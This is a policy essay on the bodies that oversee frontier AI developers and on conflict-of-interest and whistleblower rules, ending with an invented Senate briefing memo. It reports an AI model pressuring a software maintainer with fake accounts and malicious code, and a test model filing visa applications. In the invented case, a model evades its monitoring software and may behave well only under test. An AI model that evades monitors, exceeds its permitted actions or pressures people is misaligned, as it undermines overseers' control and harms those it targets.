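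The experience of the Montreal committees also suggests seeking expertise from outside the AI developers. Companies that use AI resemble the telephone manufacturers more than the chemical producers. A bank or hospital that runs AI agents on its own systems wants them to be safe and earns nothing from selling them, and Hugging Face has direct experience of a containment failure. Engineers at these organizations could challenge a developer's claim that a safeguard is impractical, though the organizations may also want cheap models quickly and have little reason to worry about harm to others.

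The FDA's exception for expertise that only company employees have would usually apply to unreleased AI models, unless the government first got its own access to those models.

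## Who stands between AI companies and governments now

If government experts have tested a model, legislators can check what a company's researchers tell them about it. The US Commerce Department has had a testing centre since the Biden administration. First called the US AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Britain has a larger testing body, the European Union and the United Nations have expert panels, and private organizations do some of the same work. Most of these bodies see only what AI companies choose to show them.

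### CAISSI

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for national security risks, Newsday reported.

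Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details of this vetting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Without those details, they can't prepare for the tests. A researcher at a large company may end up explaining the government's framework to a legislator who has never read it.

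CAISSI is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has since filled in.

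CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The details might help attackers, which could be a good reason to withhold them, but publishing just a list of the models it has tested would remove some of the doubt. A similar list would do the same for a developer's own tests.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked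 to report informally to a White House office. All of this comes from unnamed sources, though their accounts agree.

Political control of this kind is a different problem from regulatory capture, which by Carpenter and Moss's definition requires an industry to act deliberately. The Associated Press found some critics who worried that the White House might politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and others who worried that CAISSI's findings might be muted in deference to technology companies. There is more evidence for the first worry. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which a company trying to weaken it would be unlikely to do. But a company might also welcome a well-funded tester that keeps its findings private.

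Other people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but a better-funded CAISSI that published nothing would be more useful to the White House than to Congress. The old Office of Technology Assessment answered to both parties, and the Health Effects Institute answers to an agency and an industry. CAISSI answers only to the executive branch, so it has no other overseer to appeal to if the White House dislikes a finding.

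### Testers who come from AI companies and go back to them

CAISI needs people who understand advanced models, and many of those people work for AI companies or used to. Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. He was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and gave up that seat to join the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

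Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or a spouse's, unless they have a waiver. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but shares in a private company are not. The ban also covers rules aimed at a single industry, so a government tester who still held private shares in a frontier developer usually could not test that developer's models or help write standards for frontier developers.

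The rules on loyalty are looser. For a year, a new official should normally avoid matters in which a former employer is a party, though the agency can allow an exception if its need for the person is great enough. Someone who has just left OpenAI and sold their shares would therefore sit out a test of an OpenAI model. They could still help design a test for every developer, because that work has no named parties. Their knowledge is most useful in that work, but habits of thought from one company could also do the most damage there.

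Officials who personally worked on a specific matter with named parties can never represent a new employer to the government on that matter after they leave. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Neither rule stops anyone from taking a new job or advising colleagues there behind the scenes.

Laffont and Tirole worried that an official might hide a finding in the hope of getting a job. The criminal law treats a prospective employer's interests as the official's own, but only once the two are negotiating. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic one day but isn't negotiating with it has no conflict of interest under that law, and it's hard to see how any rule could cover someone in that position.

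Recusal can also leave a small agency short of staff. Suppose CAISI has four people who can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and two of them left Google in the past year. Recusing both from a test of a Google model would halve the team, and the smaller team may miss more than a biased tester would. A sensible compromise is to let the two former Google employees answer questions about how the model works while the others run the test and write up the result.

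### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The companies agreed on four layers of checks:

- Controls inside the company would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
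- A separate internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
- A committee of independent board members would receive reports from the other three layers.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an expert's commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, called the safeguards sensible but criticized the pledge for relying on words like "believe" and "should".

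The companies have since added dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

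Each company will choose its own auditor and, presumably, pay the bill. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire and pay their pollution auditors under a similar arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

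The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the pay or the rechecking mattered most. Rechecking is also easier with smoke than with AI safeguards. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company monitors its models well enough. It is therefore probably more important in AI audits that the auditor's income not depend on the company's goodwill, because a slanted judgement is harder to detect than an invented number.

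Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and investors can sue over false accounts. No federal body inspects AI auditors, and the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The auditors' reports go to the company's board committee, so a company researcher who tells a senator that "our external auditor found no problems" may be accurately describing a report that the senator will never see.

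### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump assigned follow-up on the accord to a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force promised to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its three vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was for years a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Another, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is a former Uber executive.

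*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The group commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The study's value will depend on who drafts it, because federal law allows people with conflicts of interest to serve on such councils if the government certifies that it needs them, as it long did for the FDA's committees.

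Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other failures, and it could matter more than the study. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Representative Casar had to write letters to get partial answers about Anthropic's earlier incidents, so a standing channel would be an improvement, at least for the officials who receive the reports. But the accord gives those officials no power to punish a company that does not report, and Congress will see the reports only if the task force passes them on.

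### A standards body paid for by industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American brokers fund and that regulates them under a government agency's supervision. Within days the administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization.

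Hassabis argued that most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. CAISSI's $10 million seems to support his argument. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A smaller company might worry because a fixed cost takes a larger share of its revenue. A $5 million test would take 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year, and 5 per cent at one earning $100 million.

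The most detailed critique is the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three experts, one of whom, Elham Tabassi, used to advise the government's standards institute on AI. They compare the plan to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid for the ratings. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors can develop industry ties over time. The three experts therefore propose using only neutral funding to define "safe" and "tested", while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment.

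This division is sound, because an AI company gains much more from influencing the definition of "safe" than from influencing the servers. It resembles the arrangement at the Health Effects Institute, where industry helps pay for the research but does not choose the scientists. It is less clear who would supply the neutral money. The government is the obvious source, but a White House that can reassign CAISI's staff could also cut off a standards writer's grant.

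Critics of the plan disagree about whether industry or government control is the greater danger. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that self-regulators can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, fears a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. The record of the ratings agencies supports Steele's worry, and the recent history of CAISI supports Gadinis's. A body funded by both industry and government, with a board that neither could dismiss, would be less exposed to pressure from either.

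Access to models may matter even more than money. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations note that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Under the Hassabis plan, companies would at first submit models voluntarily and would later have to submit them before a US release. Until submission becomes mandatory, the testers could lose their access by publishing something a company dislikes.

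### Congress

Only Congress can make testing compulsory across the country, and whoever drafts such a law has to decide who does the tests. Government testers can have a legal right of entry and don't depend on customers, but they answer to whoever is president. Private verifiers can hire faster and pay more, but they need clients. The Gujarat experiment suggests a compromise in which the government licenses and assigns the verifiers, and developers pay into a common fund. When a company researcher comments on a draft bill, it would be useful to ask which of these arrangements their employer prefers, and why.

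Lawmakers need somebody to explain such choices. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives plans briefings by developers and independent experts. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley thinks is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus also wants to help members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI. These members probably have the least expert help of their own, so briefings may help them the most but also mislead them most easily.

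House rules bar a caucus from employing its own staff or accepting private money or services to support its work. This keeps out the kind of funder that paid for the Horizon fellows. It also means only the members' own aides can check a briefing afterwards, so much depends on whom the members invite and whether the independent experts have seen the same evidence as the developers.

### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

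Britain's AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of a government department. Like CAISSI, it needs companies' consent to test unreleased models, and it recruits from them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike CAISSI, it still publishes. In October 2026 it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test itself, so the report embarrassed it as well as Anthropic.

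The main threat to the UK AI Security Institute's independence is that the department funding it also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In 2025 the government signed partnership agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute has still published awkward findings so far, but a minister hoping for a new data centre might prefer a gentler report.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives companies less influence. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the experts who write the report decide its contents, whereas governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line. Industry reviewers comment on drafts alongside other reviewers, so a company can point out a mistake but cannot insist on a change. But the writers depend mostly on published evidence. A reviewer from a frontier developer who knows of an unpublished result that contradicts a paragraph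 may not be free to mention it, and the writers would have no way to find out.

The EU's AI Act has the strictest conflict rule of the group. The European Commission picks a scientific panel whose members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must also publish a declaration of interests, whereas the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that a developer would rather keep private, although the Commission decides whether to do so. Because no current employee of a frontier developer can join, the panel has to learn what the newest models do from documents and tests.

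The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. These rules don't exclude company researchers, so one could help write the panel's annual summary, much as an oil company scientist can help write an IPCC chapter. The panel makes no recommendations and has no inspection powers.

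### METR and the Frontier Model Forum

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. This avoids the usual conflict of interest in which auditors are paid by the companies they audit, but METR can still examine only what a company lets it see.

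METR's work on Anthropic in November 2026 went further than most outside reviews. Anthropic gave METR internal data, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

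Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but a company protecting a trade secret would also give it. Readers can see METR's estimate but can't retrace much of the reasoning behind it, so they have to trust METR. They have some grounds to, because METR contradicted the company that had given it access and told readers how important the missing evidence was.

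This suggests that in any outside review of a frontier developer, the company may cut details, but the reviewer should at least be free to state a conclusion and say whether the cuts affect it, even if the company objects. Officials with security clearances could then read the full version. In the United States, CAISI would be a natural choice for this job, if legislators could count on hearing what it found.

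The Frontier Model Forum does not claim to be independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined later, and the members fund it. It publishes technical papers on testing and safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. Officials can treat it as they would any trade association. It is a good source on how companies secure a model's files, since rivals have little reason to mislead anyone about that, but a poor one on whether they should train a stronger model.

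### Where each body is weakest

A legal right to see unreleased models could strengthen almost every body in the table, but several of them have a bigger weakness than lack of access.

| Body | Who chooses its people | How it learns about unreleased models | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US executive branch | Voluntary agreements with developers | White House influence, with findings no longer public |
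| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Reports from companies | No new legal power behind its demands |
| The accord's external auditors | The company under audit | Whatever that company shows them | The company can replace an auditor it dislikes |
| Proposed industry-funded standards body | Not settled | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Large developers could shape the definition of "safe" |
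| House AI caucus | Members of the House join by choice | Briefings | No staff of its own to check what briefers tell it |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Voluntary agreements with developers | Its department also courts AI companies |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with a panel that governments nominate | Mostly published evidence | Unpublished results stay out of reach |
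| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Requests through the Commission | The Commission decides whether to act |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Mostly published evidence | No power to obtain evidence |
| METR | METR itself | Permission from each developer | The developer decides what readers may see |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members' own knowledge | Silence on anything its members would rather not raise |

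## Rules for the individual adviser and a worked briefing

Any congressional committee can invite a safety researcher from a frontier developer to a briefing. US rules require the researcher to disclose very little about their own interests, and their employer may forbid them to discuss much of what the committee wants to know.

### Lobbying law and the House witness form

The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbying contact as any oral or written communication with a covered official, including a legislator's aide, on a client's behalf about legislation, rules or policy. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as the client. The law exempts testimony to a committee, comments on a proposed rule, published articles, and written answers to an official's request for specific information, but not conversations. If committee staff drafting a bill ask a researcher how well safety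 tests work, a written answer is exempt, but the same answer in a meeting probably counts as a lobbying contact.

Even so, the researcher will rarely count as a lobbyist. To count as one, a person must make more than one contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for the client on lobbying over three months, which is about 13 working days, including preparation. A researcher who briefed six senators in that period and spent a day on each would fall well short. The public register may therefore list the company's lobbyists but omit the scientist whose briefing mattered more.

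House hearings have a separate disclosure rule called Truth in Testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), witnesses from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae and list any hearing-related federal grants, federal contracts or payments from foreign governments that they or their organization received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organization with an interest in the subject. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the House added the fiduciary question in January 2021 and that withholding information from a committee is a federal crime.

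The rule doesn't cover salary, shares or who approved the testimony. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) for a hearing that December. Graham named Anthropic as the organization represented, answered "N/A" to the fiduciary question, and volunteered that Anthropic had unpaid testing agreements with the American and British government testers. The form had no question about shares, so readers couldn't learn from it whether Graham owned any in Anthropic.

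Witnesses also leave out things that the rule does cover. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that no witness from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had listed any federal grants, although its annual report named six US government offices as major donors. The witnesses may have thought the grants were unrelated to their hearings, and the rule lets them make that judgement. At a 2019 hearing on Chinese influence in Europe, three of the four witnesses came from think tanks with relevant European funding, but only two disclosed it, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop.

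Committees can add their own questions. The Natural Resources Committee asks about lawsuits involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks whether witnesses are negotiating for foreign money. A committee that handles AI could ask about shares without waiting for the whole House to change its rule. This would still not cover Senate hearings, or private briefings, since those briefings require no form.

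### Codes for scientific advisers

The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) requires committee members to declare any interest that the public might reasonably think could influence them, including research funding and past expert testimony. The committee publishes the declarations. Members should withdraw from discussions in which they have a conflict, and the minutes should record the withdrawal.

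The code covers committee members, not outside witnesses. But the Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in Britain, applies its own guidance to scientists who only visit a committee to present their research, according to *The FSA Approach to Managing the Interests of Its External Scientific Advisers*. The agency's *Declaration of Interests Form* for committee members covers the past five years by default. A food company scientist who presents one study in London may therefore have to declare more than an AI company researcher who testifies in Washington.

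The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, exclude people with financial conflicts of interest from the committees that write their conclusions. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) exempts shareholdings worth less than $15,000 but sets no minimum for income. An AI company researcher could not join a committee on AI testing even after selling every share, because of their salary. The Academies can make an exception if they cannot find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict, but they must publish the exception. Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone who remains open to new evidence, though the Academies may add members who disagree.

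The Academies began tightening this policy in 2017, after revelations that committee members had not disclosed industry ties (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). POGO (2021) pointed to a 2011 report that argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the report's 19 panel members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of the study. POGO also criticized the Academies for omitting their own financial ties to drug companies from a report on drug prices, a conflict that rules about individual members would not cover.

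### What the employer can restrict

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the law had offered him little protection. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or other violations, but the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

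California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Putting this burden on the company matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company gave an unrelated reason, the executive disputes it, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

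SB 53 might protect a researcher who tells a federal agency about a danger but not one who tells a senator. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a "federal authority" or certain people inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure. An older California law appears to cover any employee who tells a public hearing about a violation of the law, but not one who describes a danger that breaks no law.

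The law also has gaps in its coverage and penalties. SB 53 applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. In January 2026 the institute could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as having done so, though more companies probably have since. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for some other violations of SB 53. The institute expects whistleblowers to be able to sue for damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore can't be sure of recovering damages.

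In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report security weaknesses in AI or violations of AI law. Grassley's office said in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discouraged disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the pending proposals.

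Whistleblower laws protect warnings about danger or lawbreaking, but they do not give an employee the right to share ordinary test results or to tell a committee that the employer's preferred bill is weak. Companies can also review what their researchers publish, as OpenAI did when Miles Brundage worked there. Some review protects security or corrects mistakes and some protects the company's message, but readers of the final text can't tell which happened.

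A planned share sale gives staff another reason to stay silent. US securities law limits publicity that might promote the shares before the regulator clears the sale, and it makes the company liable for misleading investors, so lawyers tend to tell staff to say nothing about the business in public. These rules do not forbid a researcher to answer a committee's questions. But an unpublished test result that could move the share price may be inside information, and officials who hear it are barred from trading on it. Securities rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a prospectus played down a danger that the company's own safety team had documented, an employee could report that even where SB 53 did not apply.

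### An invented briefing

The following case is invented, including the company, the people, the test results and the bill. The staff of a Senate committee write to an alignment researcher at Larkfield, a frontier developer. They ask whether safety tests can be trusted and whether Congress should require outside testing. The researcher owns Larkfield shares worth about $600,000. The first draft of the reply reads:

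> Our tests are rigorous, and our newest model passed them. In 400 simulated office tasks, it tried to get around its monitoring software only 6 times. But the science of testing is young, and no test can prove that a model is safe. Detailed rules would lock in today's methods. Congress should therefore pass the Testing Assurance Bill, which makes every developer hire a qualified outside tester and keeps the results confidential for security reasons. I would be glad to send some wording.

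The figures are correct. The draft looks like a concession because the bill requires outside testing, but the developer would choose and pay the tester, as the factories in Gujarat once did. Larkfield also set the standard that its model "passed". The inference marked by "therefore" has the least support, because doubts about testing could equally justify a stricter bill.

### Rewriting it

The researcher starts again with their own position.

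> I work for Larkfield and own shares in it worth about $600,000. Larkfield supports the Testing Assurance Bill. These interests probably make me overrate our tests and too wary of rules that let someone else choose the tester. I also designed some of the tests and want them to matter.

The evidence for disclosure is mixed. FDA voting records suggest that a stake in a single company is the kind to worry about, and official codes in Britain and the United States require disclosure. But in the coin-jar experiments, listeners who knew which way the adviser leaned still did not correct for it enough. The researcher should send the disclosure when accepting the invitation, while the committee can still invite somebody else, and should not expect it to remove the bias from the advice that follows.

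Next the researcher separates what the tests found from what the company made of it.

> In 400 simulated office tasks, the model tried to get around its monitoring software in 6. After two outside testers rewrote the tasks to look more like real work, it tried in 31 of 400. Before the test, we decided that up to 8 attempts would be a pass. That limit was a judgement I helped to make, and a stricter team could reasonably have chosen zero. These results do not settle whether Congress should require outside testing. I give my own recommendation after the options.

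The first draft omitted the outside result, and that omission is easier to notice when the findings are presented on their own. The support for this step comes from official practice and argument, not experiments. Under the British code, committees should distinguish options that reflect different readings of the evidence from options that involve social, ethical or economic considerations. Sheila Jasanoff would object that values also shaped the findings, since somebody chose the 400 tasks. Explaining who set the pass mark partly answers that objection.

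The researcher then adds confidence levels.

> I am almost certain that the model sometimes tries to get around monitoring. I am about 80 per cent confident that our tests would expose a model that did so often. I am no more than 50 per cent confident that they would expose a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test. I would raise that figure if someone found a reliable way to disguise tests from a model and our results stayed the same.

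A statistical margin of error would be a poor substitute. For 6 attempts in 400 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.2 per cent. The outside testers' rate of nearly 8 per cent fell above that range, because the interval allows for chance within one set of tasks but not for the choice of tasks. Experiments give fairly good evidence that admitting doubt doesn't reduce trust in scientists. There is much less evidence that it improves officials' decisions, though a stated probability at least lets them check the researcher's record later.

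The next paragraph covers what Larkfield has held back.

> Larkfield ran 14 safety tests on this model and has published 9. It withheld one because the details could help someone build a biological weapon. It does not let me discuss the other four or say whether their results were good or bad. Company lawyers read this memo and removed one sentence about an unannounced product.

This step has the strongest support of all, from the tobacco archives, the economic models of disclosure and Representative Casar's letters to Anthropic. But nobody has measured how much a paragraph like this one helps. SB 53 offers a precedent. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

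If Larkfield refuses to let the researcher give these numbers, the researcher could write that the company does not allow them to say how many tests it ran. If Larkfield forbids even that, declining the briefing would be better than sending a memo that looks complete but isn't. The researcher shouldn't hint at secret information, because the committee couldn't check the hint. If one of the hidden results reveals a grave danger, the researcher should get a lawyer's advice and report it through a legally protected channel.

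The researcher now replaces the case for the company's bill with a table of options.

| Option | Advantage | Main drawback | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new federal rule | No cost, and state laws still apply | Developers mostly choose what to reveal | Cheapest |
| Compulsory list of all tests, with reasons for withholding results | Officials can see what is missing | The list does not show whether the tests were good | Small cost, some embarrassment |
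| Testing Assurance Bill | Quick to start | The tester depends on the developer's goodwill | Modest cost, and Larkfield's preference |
| Licensed testers, assigned at random and paid from a common fund | The tester has less reason to please the developer | There may be too few qualified testers | Larkfield loses control over who tests its models |
| Government testers who can delay a release | Officials get a legal right to see models | The government has to hire the staff, who may face political pressure | Most expensive, since sales could be delayed |

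Below the table the researcher writes: "I prefer the fourth option. Larkfield prefers the third." The experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that the fourth arrangement works better for factories, but only suggestive evidence for AI. The evidence for listing options is weaker. It rests mainly on Roger Pielke's argument for honest brokers and on the Office of Technology Assessment's record of serving both parties, but Britain's Warnock Commission did well by narrowing the choice. A list can also mislead if the writer pads it with bad ideas to make a favourite look moderate, so the researcher could ask a supporter of each option whether its row is fair.

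A rival view comes next.

> Please speak to one of the two outside testers next. She has read our logs and thinks our pass mark is far too lenient.

Economic models give good support for naming a critic, provided that the critic leans the other way and has seen the same evidence. One laboratory study of legislative committees also supports it, but there is little evidence from real hearings. The researcher might be tempted to name a weak critic, so it would be better to suggest several and let the staff choose. At a House hearing, members of the minority party can also insist on choosing witnesses for at least one day. The outside tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement with Larkfield, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. The researcher should therefore ask Larkfield to confirm in writing that the tester may speak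 freely.

The researcher also asks to publish the memo on the day the committee receives it. Readers can then compare it with Larkfield's other statements, much as Judge Kessler compared tobacco companies' private and public statements. Under the British code, committees should give advice in writing, follow up urgent oral advice in writing, and normally publish their advice when they give it. The archives provide reasonable evidence that companies tell different audiences different things, but no study in this field has tested whether publication makes a briefing more accurate. It could make the researcher more guarded. The code also allows for frank discussion in meetings and generally keeps names out of the minutes. The researcher can still talk to the staff in private, then add anything important and new to the published text. If Larkfield's lawyers want to wait until a share sale is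 over, the memo should give its publication date.

Finally, the researcher withdraws the offer to send wording.

> I will check whether a draft bill describes our tests correctly and send any corrections to the staff of both parties. I will not write the clauses.

This step has the weakest evidence. David Sacks cited Anthropic's authorship of a safety bill as an argument against it, which shows that company drafting can damage a bill's reputation. It doesn't show that the drafting made the bill worse, and nobody has compared AI laws that companies helped to write with those they didn't. Refusing all help would leave staff with a clumsy definition of "safety test", or with one from Larkfield's lobbyists. Corrections that both parties can read avoid most of that harm. The researcher should decline to choose who hires the tester, who sees the results and who can stop a release, because Larkfield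 has a direct stake in each.

### When open advocacy is the better choice

The researcher might be convinced that the committee should adopt the fifth option and that the others are dangerously weak. An even-handed table would then conceal their real opinion, and the reader might take its neutral tone for indifference. An honest memo would begin differently:

> I think government testers should have the power to delay the release of AI models, and this memo argues for that. It does not treat the other options fairly, so please also read something by someone who disagrees.

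Officials meet open advocates every day and know how to handle them. An urgent warning can also lose force in a table that gives "no new federal rule" as much space as the option the researcher thinks would prevent a disaster. Experiments with the American public suggest that scientists usually lose little credibility by arguing for a policy, but that may not hold for a divided committee, whose members could treat the researcher as an ally or an opponent from then on.

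Open advocacy suits a researcher whose view would cost their employer money, because the view is hard to explain by self-interest. Open advocacy also suits a committee that has already heard the evidence and is choosing between bills. Kokotajlo advocated openly in his Senate testimony, and another witness was there to supply the facts of the break-in.

An employee who advocates should speak only for themselves, on their own time, and should not let the company edit the text. Lobbying law covers communications on behalf of a client, so a researcher who speaks only for themselves falls outside it. Their legal protection is limited. SB 53 doesn't cover opinions about a bill. Another California law stops employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may protect a letter to a senator, but it would not excuse revealing confidential results.

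Advocacy is a poor choice when the researcher is the only person who can tell the committee what the tests found, because someone arguing for a bill has a reason to leave out results that weaken the argument. If Larkfield can send a colleague to present the findings, the researcher can make the case for the bill separately. Otherwise the researcher should put the findings and the argument in separate documents, have the outside tester check the findings, and send the findings to the committee first.
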